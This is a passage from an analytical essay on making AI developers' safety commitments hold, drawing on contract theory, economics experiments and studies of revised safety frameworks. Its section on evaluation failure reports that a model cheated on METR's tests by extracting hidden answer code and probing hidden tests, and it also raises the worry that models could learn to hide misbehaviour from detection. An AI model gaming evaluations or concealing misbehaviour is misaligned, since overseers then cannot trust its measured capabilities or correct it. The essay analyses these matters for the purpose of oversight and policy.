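Parties who expect to renegotiate can agree in advance how to do it. Maskin and Moore credit Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994) with the idea of setting each side's bargaining power in the contract. In the safeguards example, the developer built no safeguards because it expected to receive only half of the 80 in value they would add. If the contract let the developer make a final offer that the customer could only accept or reject, it would charge 100 with safeguards and 20 without. It would then receive the full 80 and be willing to spend the 60 that safeguards cost. The customer could ask for an upfront fee in return for accepting a weaker bargaining position.

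*Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) found that an even simpler contract can work if courts can verify delivery. It lets the seller decide whether to deliver, and sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz) tested option contracts on 490 people and found that the contracts encouraged investment even in a setting where, under standard theory, they should be useless.

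But these remedies depend on what a court can observe. Lülfesmann (1997), in *Incomplete Contracts, Non-Verifiable Quality, and Renegotiation*, points out that the court must be able to tell who caused a breakdown in trade. The contract must also be able to distinguish a good version of the product from a cheap one. Otherwise, a seller with the right to deliver will deliver the cheap one and has no reason to invest in anything better. In Lülfesmann's model, the parties do better if both can refuse the trade, because the buyer can then turn away poor work.

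AI safeguards are hard to describe precisely in a contract. A developer entitled to release its model once it has installed "appropriate filters" may install the cheapest filters that fit the description. This is a good reason to let an evaluator reject inadequate safeguards, but the evaluator could also use that power to extract other concessions.

The parties might instead promise never to renegotiate. Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that fully rational parties should be able to bind themselves this way, but Moore and Oliver Hart wrote a rebuttal. Even if Maskin and Tirole are right in principle, a total ban would keep bad triggers in force along with good ones. A narrower rule could forbid changes between the first test result and the planned release date, when the developer has most to gain from them, unless an independent body finds that the test was faulty.

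The parties to a contract may agree to ignore any terms they wrote about renegotiation. According to Maskin and Moore, Aghion and colleagues do not consider what happens if the parties abandon their contract altogether. Such terms can improve bargaining within a contract, but they protect outsiders only if someone other than the parties can insist on them.

### Notice, public reasons and defaults

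A developer that disputes a test result may care more about what it can do during the dispute than about winning it. Suppose delaying release costs the developer 10 a week for ten weeks, and a dispute takes four weeks to settle. If it may release the model during the dispute, it saves 40 even when its objection is hopeless. If it publishes the model's weights, it cannot take them back when it loses. The developer gains nothing from such an objection if the safeguards must stay on until the dispute is settled.

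This default lets the evaluator cost the developer 10 a week by stalling. A deadline alone does not help. If the safeguards lapse at the deadline, the developer can stall until then, and if they continue past it, the evaluator still has no reason to hurry. The contract therefore needs an independent person who must decide by a certain date.

Waivers are easier to give in private, so a contract can require the parties to announce any change, with reasons, perhaps thirty days before it takes effect. Customers, employees and regulators could then object before the model was released. The Seoul signatories' undertaking to publish their changes would be more useful with such a notice period. But notice only helps if someone who reads it has the power or influence to stop the change. If the reasons depend on confidential test results, an independent reader should see the full version.

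Notice would be particularly useful when a developer invokes an escape clause. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, described an early version of such a clause in a talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). A developer could continue development if it considered the existing risk intolerable but thought that stopping would make it worse. In return, it would have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was now real. Painter thought companies still needed to work out the details of these duties, including what would count as calling for intervention. Without a notice period, a company could carry out all these duties on the day it released the model.

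### When a promise enforces itself

Businesses keep many promises that no court would enforce, because they want to keep doing business with each other. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) studies these relational contracts, which have to be self-enforcing. Their advantage is that they can depend on things that both parties can see but neither can prove to a judge.

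Suppose the developer in the worked example makes the same promise for every new model. Each promise earns it 30 and costs it 20 in expected delay, so it gains 10 per model cycle. Then one model turns out to be dangerous. If the developer breaks its promise, it saves 100 immediately, but nobody will ever pay for its promises again. Let d be its discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of money received a cycle from now. The future gains it loses are worth

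10d + 10d² + 10d³ + … = 10d/(1 − d).

The developer keeps its promise only if this is at least 100:

10d/(1 − d) ≥ 100, so 10d ≥ 100 − 100d, and d ≥ 100/110 ≈ 0.91.

If r is the interest rate per cycle, then d = 1/(1 + r), and the promise holds as long as r is at most 10 percent. For a developer that releases a major model every six months, that limit is about 21 percent a year, and many companies could stay within it.

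Baker and colleagues derive a general condition of the same form. The two parties' combined temptation to break the agreement must not exceed 1/r times the gain per period from continuing it rather than taking their best alternative. The temptations can be combined because a fixed payment can shift future gains towards whichever party is more tempted to break the agreement.

The promise becomes much weaker if the relationship might end before the developer benefits from keeping it. With an interest rate of 5 percent and a 10 percent chance in each cycle that the relationship ends anyway, d falls to 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. The lost future gains are then worth only 60, so the developer breaks its promise.

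Rivalry between developers can do the same by increasing the temptation to break the promise. If a competitor is about to release a similar model and the developer would lose 500 by delaying, d must be at least 0.98. Competition between evaluators can also make the promise harder to sustain. Suppose a developer that breaks its promise can sign a weaker one with a less demanding evaluator and still gain 6 per cycle. It then loses only 4 per cycle, so d must be at least 0.96. Baker and colleagues similarly find that an acceptable fallback can make a better relationship impossible to sustain. Standard terms for all evaluators, which Brundage and colleagues favour, would make the fallback less attractive.

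A short horizon is worse still. Even a developer that does not discount the future needs ten more cycles to lose 100, so if it expects the race to end after five more models, it has only 50 to lose. If everyone knows which model will be the last, nobody will pay for the promise attached to it, because the developer will have no future business to protect. Nothing then enforces the promise before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

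Finally, customers can only punish breaches they recognise. If they notice half, the expected loss per cycle is 5 and d must be at least 0.95. The calculation also leaves out the 290 of harm to everyone else, which matters only to the extent that customers care about it. Self-enforcement is therefore most reliable when developers expect a long future and lose fairly little by delaying, and when outsiders can easily tell whether a trigger has occurred.

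### Who declares the trigger and how hard they look

If the developer decides whether the trigger has been met, it can avoid most of these remedies by never declaring that it has. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to choose the tests and the standards for judging the results, instead of checking results from tests the company selected. Under their proposal, the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

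If a contract's trigger is "a published finding", a company with the right to block publication could prevent the trigger from occurring. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that none of its conclusions changed as a result of OpenAI's review.

The trigger also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. Painter warns that companies can easily present an exploratory test as proof that a model is not dangerous. To show what a model can't do, testers have to give it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. A contract could require this and specify the time, tools and access that testers receive. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. A contract should also treat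 an unfinished test as no result, since a developer could otherwise pass by running out of time.

Finding a model's limits has become harder as models improve. Painter said in early 2025 that METR had designed research tasks to take human experts eight hours, and that models already did about as well on them as the experts did in two hours. He suggested that developers might eventually need triggers based on how people use a model, or on reports of incidents.

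A trigger based on incident reports could fail to activate because a model had become better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

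### When the measure fails

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how cheating can make a precise number useless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer in one task, and used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests in others.

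The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts. The table shows how a hypothetical contract clause requiring extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours would have applied. No real contract is known to contain this clause.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Invented 40-hour clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
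| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – | Met |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, so a contract using its method would have clearly placed the model below the threshold. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Under this rule, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, which makes its developer less likely to have to add safeguards. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so the parties could argue about those too.

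Discarding the attempts, which seems more neutral, left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A contract that referred only to the time horizon would not have allowed this judgement.

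The parties can decide in advance who benefits from uncertainty. If the clause applies when any part of the confidence interval is at or above 40 hours, it covers GPT-5.6 Sol even when METR counts cheating as failure, because the interval reaches 40. If the whole interval must be above 40 hours, the clause doesn't cover the model under either scoring rule for which the table gives an interval. Developers would prefer the second version.

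The cautious version would cause more false alarms. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A cautious five-hour clause would have applied to that model, although the best estimate was little more than half the threshold.

A contract should also specify what happens if the test breaks down. It could name a second test, or let an independent body choose one, and require the safeguards to stay on in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. If a finding that a model is safe lapses, the safeguards should come back on without anyone first having to prove they are needed.

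### Precise triggers and vague ones

The invented 40-hour clause could miss a model with a 20-hour time horizon that was exceptionally good at one kind of cyberattack, and a developer could avoid the clause by keeping a model at 39 hours. Precise triggers also become outdated, especially in advance commitments. The parties may choose a test two years before the model exists, and the test may be too easy to measure anything useful by the time the model is built.

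Vague triggers, such as "meaningful help" to a novice, can cover dangers nobody foresaw. But a developer that stands to lose 100 from delay can afford to spend 20 on experts who will argue that the help was not meaningful. Vague triggers also weaken self-enforcement, because customers may not be able to tell a broken promise from an honest disagreement.

Drafters can combine the two by using a precise test to trigger the safeguards and an independent panel to decide whether to lift them. In the earlier example, the test flagged 18 dangerous models and 32 harmless ones out of every 100. Delaying all 50 costs 5,000 and prevents harm of 5,400, a net benefit of 400. If the panel then clears 24 of the harmless models, but also 2 of the dangerous ones by mistake, the remaining 24 delays cost 2,400 and prevent harm of 4,800, which raises the net benefit to 2,400.

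The panel could also use a vaguer standard to stop dangerous models the test had missed. But the panel's value depends on its judgement and independence. If it cleared half of the flagged models at random, the net benefit would fall to 200, and if it cleared every model the developer asked it to, there would be no benefit.

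## Experiments and simulations on promises and renegotiation

Economic models usually treat an old contract as a fallback that determines what each side gets if later talks fail. If that were its only effect, a developer and an evaluator with a given fallback would reach the same deal whether or not they had signed anything before. Economists have tested this by having students trade imaginary goods for small amounts of real money.

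### Renegotiating a contract and bargaining afresh

*Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) came closest to comparing an agreement made before the facts are known with one made afterwards. In the experiment, a seller offers to deliver a good on Wednesday at a set price, before either side knows which day the buyer will need it. The good is worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other. Wednesday is the right day 40 percent of the time. When it isn't, the buyer can ask for delivery on the right day. That delivery costs the seller between 0 and 40, instead of the usual 20. The seller can agree at no extra charge or demand a markup. If the buyer refuses the markup, the good arrives on Wednesday at the original price.

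The pairs in a comparison group never signed a contract. Each pair received the delivery day, costs and fallback payoffs of a pair that had signed one, so both groups had the same choices and money at stake. Forty-six Munich students played each version for 24 rounds with changing partners.

A purely selfish seller in either group would demand 49 or 50, nearly all of the buyer's gain from the change. But sellers with a contract asked for 14.9 on average, and sellers without one asked for 27.0. The published version, *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015), also puts the reduction at 45 percent. Sellers with a contract moved the delivery for free in 21 percent of cases, nearly always when the new day cost them no more than Wednesday. Sellers without a contract did so in 9 percent of cases. Buyers with a contract were also less tolerant of markups, refusing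 10 of 171 markups of 25 or less, while buyers without one refused 1 of 77.

Some of this could be a selection effect, because buyers had rejected 12 percent of the original offers, and the greediest sellers may have dropped out of the contract group before any renegotiation began. Bartling and Schmidt checked this by removing the highest 12 percent of markups from the group without contracts. The average markup in that group was still 24.3.

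These results are less encouraging for early safety commitments than they look. A developer that wants a safeguard waived is like the buyer, because it needs the other side's agreement to change the terms. The evaluator is like the seller and can ask for something in return. The earlier contract led sellers to ask for less in exchange for a change. Once renegotiation began, the two sides moved the delivery about 94 percent of the time. Both usually gained and no outsider lost anything, so nobody had much reason to defend the original terms. The experiment therefore shows that an earlier agreement affects the price of a change, but it gives little evidence about whether the agreement can prevent a change that would harm other people.

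Bartling and Schmidt also ran versions in which two sellers first competed for the contract, which drove down the original price.

| | Average original price | Markup with a contract | Markup without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | 64.3 | 14.9 | 27.0 |
| Two competing sellers | 24.8 | about 35 | 40.0 |

Sellers who had accepted a low price tried to recover the difference later, and competition affected markups only through that low price. A developer that accepts harsh terms to win a government contract may similarly feel entitled to better ones once it has the contract. Terms that both sides consider fair at the outset may therefore last longer than terms one side accepted under pressure.

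### Precise terms and loose ones

Many safety commitments leave room for interpretation, and each side can hope that the other will read them generously. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) studied what happens when one side is disappointed, using 328 students in Zurich as participants. Buyers chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible one with a price range, from which the buyer would pick later. Two sellers then competed for each contract.

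The seller's cost turned out to be 20 with 80 percent probability, and 80 otherwise. A rigid contract set a price too low to cover the higher cost, so no trade took place when the cost was 80. If the buyer and seller did trade, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 more and reduced the good's value to the buyer from 140 to 100. A seller who cared only about money would never choose it, but an angry one might.

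When costs were low, sellers provided low quality in 6 percent of rigid contracts and 25 percent of flexible ones, even though buyers paid an average of 51 under flexible contracts and 41 under rigid ones. Sellers accepted a poor price if it was the only one in the contract, but many retaliated if the buyer could have paid more but chose not to. Buyers earned an average of 77.9 from rigid contracts and 68.9 from flexible ones, although rigid contracts prevented trade a fifth of the time. Buyers could have earned more from flexible contracts than from rigid ones if high costs had been more likely.

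When Fehr and colleagues narrowed the price range by lowering the highest possible price from 140 to 95, still just enough to allow trade at the high cost, sellers facing that cost provided normal quality 95 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. In rigid contracts, low quality rose from 6 to 16 percent when a random draw set the terms instead of an auction.

An evaluator and a developer with a loosely worded agreement could have similar disputes. If the contract promises "adequate access", the evaluator may expect a month and the developer may think a week is generous. A developer that feels an evaluator has read the contract too strictly could answer requests slowly or supply the bare minimum of documents. Precise terms would leave less to resent, which is a reason to accept some rigidity even though it makes precise triggers go out of date.

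However, people may be able to avoid these disputes by talking. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015) describes a related experiment by Brandts, Charness and Ellman in which buyers and sellers could exchange messages freely throughout the trading phase. There was less conflict under both kinds of contract, and flexible contracts became clearly better than rigid ones. These pairs did not face competition from other sellers, and the researchers suggest that free conversation helped them become friendly and made their promises more credible. An embedded evaluator who talks to the developer's staff every day might therefore manage with looser terms than one who visits for a week. But friendliness could also make the evaluator more willing to grant a waiver.

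### When one side can change the contract alone

Developers can usually revise their safety frameworks without asking anyone. Similarly, in a 2015 experiment by Fehr and colleagues, buyers could replace the contract after learning the seller's cost. The seller could not object, but could still provide low quality. The study had 692 participants across all its versions, including some from an earlier experiment.

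Buyers with rigid contracts used this power mainly when both sides stood to gain. When the seller's cost was high, they raised the price enough to allow trade in 80 percent of cases. When it was low, they revised only 9 percent of contracts, and more than half of those revisions raised the price. They cut the agreed price just 4 percent of the time. When they did, sellers retaliated with low quality in 52 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent across all low-cost rigid contracts.

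Buyers also did better with a simple contract and the power to revise it than with a flexible contract, earning 85.4 on average instead of 80.8. Sellers did not become resentful merely because the buyer could have raised the price and didn't. For AI commitments, this suggests that a firm rule, reopened openly when circumstances really change, may cause less conflict than a rule full of exceptions, but only if the power to revise is used sparingly.

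The buyers had little reason to abuse their power. The average price in a rigid contract was 38.4 and the lowest allowed was 35, so a typical buyer could save only 3 or 4 points by cutting the price. Retaliation cost the buyer 40. According to the researchers' regression, a self-serving cut raised the chance of retaliation by about 48 percentage points, an expected loss of 19, which was far more than the cut saved. At the same rate of retaliation, a cut that saved 50 would have been profitable. Fehr and colleagues caution that the temptation in their experiment was low.

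The experiment suggests that customers, staff and evaluators would resent a developer that released a dangerous model without the promised safeguards. In the worked example, this resentment would prevent the release only if it cost the developer more than 100. The wronged seller in the laboratory could also retaliate immediately and alone. People who rely on a published safety framework often cannot retaliate, and those who can may need to coordinate.

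### Promises that nothing enforces

Most of these experiments let the injured party retaliate, but Charness and Dufwenberg, in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), tested whether people keep their word when nobody can punish them for breaking it. One player decided whether to trust another, who could then cooperate or keep more of the money. Cooperation was more common when the second player could first send a written message, which often contained a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt, because people dislike giving others less than they believe those others expect.

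Another possibility is that people dislike breaking their own word. To separate this from guilt over disappointing others, Vanberg, in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), switched some players' partners after they had exchanged messages. A player could then face someone who had received a promise from another player and still expected it to be kept. Players honoured their own promises more often than these, although guilt over disappointed expectations alone should have led them to honour both equally often.

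Companies' promises may be weaker for this reason. The executive who announces a safeguard may have left by the time a model needs it, which puts the successor in a similar position to a player with a switched partner. The successor did not personally make the promise but knows that people expect the company to keep it. Such turnover is more likely with advance commitments than with later ones, because more time passes before anyone has to keep them.

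Promises can also backfire when broken. In another version of the 2015 experiment, Fehr and colleagues let buyers with flexible contracts make a non-binding announcement of what they planned to pay. The share of sellers delivering low quality when their costs were low fell from 23 to 12 percent. About half of the buyers made an announcement, but sellers also treated the silent buyers better, apparently because they took silence as a sign that the buyer would not pay much. Buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one provoked considerably more retaliation. Similarly, a developer that promises a great deal and then retreats may face more anger than one that promised little. This would deter developers from retreating, but also from promising much.

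### A simulated race with voluntary commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied rivalry between AI developers directly in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They used a computer simulation, with no human participants or data from real companies. In it, 100 developers race each other in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

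Each race takes about 100 steps and ends with a large prize, B. In every round, a developer can work safely at speed 1, for a small cost, or unsafely at a higher speed s for free. If both work safely, they share the prize. If only one does, the unsafe developer finishes first and takes all of it. But with probability p, a disaster causes an unsafe winner to lose everything.

Ignoring the small costs and revenues along the way, two safe developers each earn B/2 over W steps, or B/2W per step. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p, so they each earn (1 − p)sB/2W. They therefore do better by working safely together if

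(1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, as in most of the simulations, this means a risk above 33 percent. But a single developer can take the whole prize by being unsafe when its rival is safe. Safe work tends to spread without any agreement only if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe:

B/2W + 0 > (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/2W), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

This requires a risk above 78 percent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, all developers would be better off if everyone worked safely, but the population drifts towards unsafe work.

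Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before each race. A commitment takes effect only if both rivals make it, and making it has a cost. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | If both have committed | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | Safe, and punishes a rival who isn't | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | – | Safe |
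| Unsafe outsider | No | – | Unsafe |

Punishment slows both developers. In one version, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. In the other, it stops the punisher altogether.

Punishers take over in the lower part of the middle range, where safety needs support. They restrain cheats by slowing them down, and make it harder for unsafe outsiders to win by racing unsafely against them. At higher risks, safe outsiders dominate, presumably because safety already gives a better payoff and they avoid the burden of committing. When punishment is too burdensome, some cheats survive. An outside institution that punishes broken commitments gets similar results without anyone having to slow down, although a weaker penalty leaves more unsafe work in the middle range.

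When the risk is below 33 percent, unsafe outsiders take over. Han and colleagues count this as a success because faster development then earns the developers more, and they criticise schemes that punish all unsafe work for discouraging such development. But their calculation includes only the developers' own payoffs. If a disaster also cost outsiders as much as the prize is worth, the same calculation would make safe work better for society at any risk above about 17 percent. If it cost them ten times the prize, the threshold would be 3 percent. Developers free to stay outside the agreement would ignore these losses, so a voluntary scheme would leave too many of them working unsafely.

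The commitments are also less voluntary than most AI companies' promises. Developers can choose whether to join, but those that join face punishment if they break their word. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to ensure this.

Timing matters less in the simulation than it would in reality. Cheats intend to break their promise from the start. No developer promises sincerely and then decides during a race that the promise is too burdensome because a test has shown what its model can do. Rivals also know at once when someone has cheated, whereas in reality outsiders may never learn that a company skipped a safety test. The simulation supports making commitments mutual and enforceable, but it can't show whether developers should make them before or after a capability is known.

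### From students to AI companies

The stakes in the Zurich experiment were small. Students earned 50 to 59 Swiss francs on average for about two hours, including a show-up fee, and retaliating cost a seller a third of a franc. An evaluator that confronts an AI developer might lose access to future models, and a customer that does so might have to replace software its whole business uses. Many people who would pay a third of a franc to punish unfairness would not pay a million. Similarly, a sense of fairness may be enough to make a seller give up 12 points of markup, but an executive whose company stands to lose $100 million by keeping a promise faces a much stronger temptation to break it.

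Some evidence suggests that people still object when real business is at stake. Fehr and colleagues cite a field experiment by Iyer and Schoar, who approached wholesalers of custom-made pens in India, made a deal and then pressed them for a lower price. Many refused, even though this meant losing a valuable sale. However, the wholesalers were defending their own income, whereas an evaluator that grants a waiver may lose very little income.

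Promises may also hold better outside the laboratory than these experiments suggest. In the experiments by Bartling and Schmidt and by Fehr and colleagues, the students were anonymous and changed partners every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Unlike the students, developers deal repeatedly with the same few evaluators and governments, which gives them an added reason to keep their promises.

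Executives also answer to other people. A student who kept an unprofitable promise gave up their own money, whereas an executive would be spending the money of shareholders, who can replace an executive they disagree with. But employees who joined because of the company's promises may threaten to leave if it breaks them.

None of the trading experiments included outsiders whom a changed deal could harm, so they can't show whether a developer and evaluator who feel they should treat each other fairly would feel the same about the public.

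## How developers have rewritten their published safety frameworks

Most old versions of the developers' safety frameworks are still available, so outsiders can check what happened to each promise. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute did this in *Silent Revision*, the only systematic measurement so far.

### Tracing each commitment

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the developers had issued more than one labelled version. For twelve of their revisions, Zhu looked for each earlier commitment in the later version and then searched the later version for new commitments, which produced 710 entries.

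A commitment here is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Zhu recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added each commitment. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.

A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording alone does not count. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because such a list defines what the developer must cover, but dropping an illustration that follows "for example" is not. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

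Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without revealing the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the two rates are

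strict rate = (P + S)/(A + P + S), lenient rate = S/(A + P + S).

If a developer drops one of its evaluation triggers and reports only that it has "updated" its triggers, the change counts as silent under the strict rate but not under the lenient one.

### Mostly weaker, with many additions

Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75 percent, with a 95% confidence interval of 70 to 80 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, so 43 percent of them had been weakened, removed or relocated after a single revision. Some commitments are counted more than once because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each revised their frameworks several times.

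| Revision | New version | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Oct 2024 | 73 | 47 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Feb 2026 | 69 | 56 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Apr 2025 | 41 | 30 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Sep 2025 | 33 | 17 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
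| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Apr 2026 | 39 | 6 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Apr 2026 | 49 | 11 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Feb 2026 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Jul 2026 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI first to second draft | Feb 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI second draft to August 2025 | Aug 2025 | 42 | 17 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI August to December 2025 | Dec 2025 | 43 | 1 | 5 | – | – |
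| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | Jun 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | – | – |

In nine of the twelve revisions, most changes to existing commitments weakened them. The exceptions are Meta's revision; xAI's December 2025 revision, which changed only four existing commitments; and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which strengthened ten and weakened six. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now starts to assess and mitigate some risks before a model reaches a capability threshold. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats and well-resourced groups other than governments.

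The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. The count of new commitments is somewhat inflated, because Naver's 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary page, and some of the Naver commitments counted as new may be old.

A count of clauses also cannot show whether a framework has become stronger overall, because it gives every commitment the same weight. Meta added 57 commitments, but it also changed its response to a "high" risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six counts as one weakening, the same as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause training.

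### A threshold that lost its number

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached that threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

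Suppose AI progressed at a rate of 100 units a year in 2020–2024 and 150 in 2025, and a new model then raised the rate to 210. Under the old wording, progress would be 2.1 times the 2020–2024 rate, which meets the threshold. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind could choose 2025 as its baseline, find a 40 percent increase, and argue that this is not substantial. Someone else could choose a slower period and reach the opposite conclusion.

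Removing "can" may matter even more than removing the number. A model that could double the pace of research might have met the old threshold in testing. Under the new wording, it meets the threshold only after someone has used it to accelerate research, and by then some of the danger may already be present.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu counts this as a partial announcement, because the company disclosed that the definitions had changed but not that this one had become vaguer. In the same revision, Google DeepMind also made a stricter commitment, extending its safety reviews for advanced research capabilities to large deployments inside the company, where a model with those capabilities would probably do most of its work.

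xAI also removed a numerical threshold. In December 2025, it required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. By June 2026, it had replaced this requirement with a general risk criterion that contains no number.

### Outside testers

Zhu found 20 material changes to commitments about third parties, the smallest of the study's nine categories. Developers published an account for 17 of these changes, and on the strict reading the accounts did not identify 10 of the 17 (59 percent). This figure is only a rough guide because the interval is wide, from 36 to 78 percent.

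In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its releases. Under the second version, according to METR's comparison, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". This change is not among the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog. The original promise did not specify who would get access or for how long, but it applied whether or not OpenAI decided that outside testing was needed.

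xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, test its safeguards. The August version dropped this. Anthropic moved its expectations for security audits from its main policy into a separate compliance document. The old text listed independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based audits and attacks by expert testers, while the new one promises regular testing and independent review.

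These changes weaken the outside checks that would help people notice other broken promises. A developer that drops a safeguard can expect criticism from the evaluator who was supposed to test it, but fewer people will be able to object if the developer has already dropped the evaluator.

### What readers could learn from the changelog

Developers published accounts of eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They failed to identify 252 of these changes on the strict reading (64 percent, interval 59 to 69) and 118 on the lenient reading (30 percent, interval 26 to 35). xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu left its 88 material changes out of both rates. Counting them all as unidentified would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

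Developers were more likely to announce that a section had changed than to announce any given change. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings and 62 percent of additions. By a standard test, a gap this large between weakenings and strengthenings would arise by chance 2.2 percent of the time. But the test assumes that the changes are independent, and the same people presumably wrote all the changes in a revision and its announcement. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, which is only borderline evidence by a sign test (p ≈ 0.07), and some of those comparisons rest on just two or four strengthenings.

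On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30. Developers were about as likely to mention the area of a change when they had weakened a commitment as when they had strengthened one. They were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that it had become stronger.

Longer accounts of a revision were not much better at identifying what had changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words and explains why the company loosened its unilateral commitments, but on the strict reading it omits two-thirds of the material changes. For instance, it does not mention that Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 is only 358 words long and omits the smallest share on the strict reading, 48 percent. Microsoft's is even shorter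 and omits the largest share, 86 percent. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

The best remedy for undisclosed changes is a redline, which marks every difference between two texts. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes. By the strict standard, Anthropic's written summaries alone would not have disclosed two of them. Even with a redline, readers must judge for themselves which edits matter and whether they weaken a commitment.

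Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of these edits corrected typing errors or links, but two of Meta's changed the substance of its framework, which remained labelled version 1.1. In March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the framework's scope, so it no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones. Meta also changed the trigger for withholding a model.

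### Reliability of the coding

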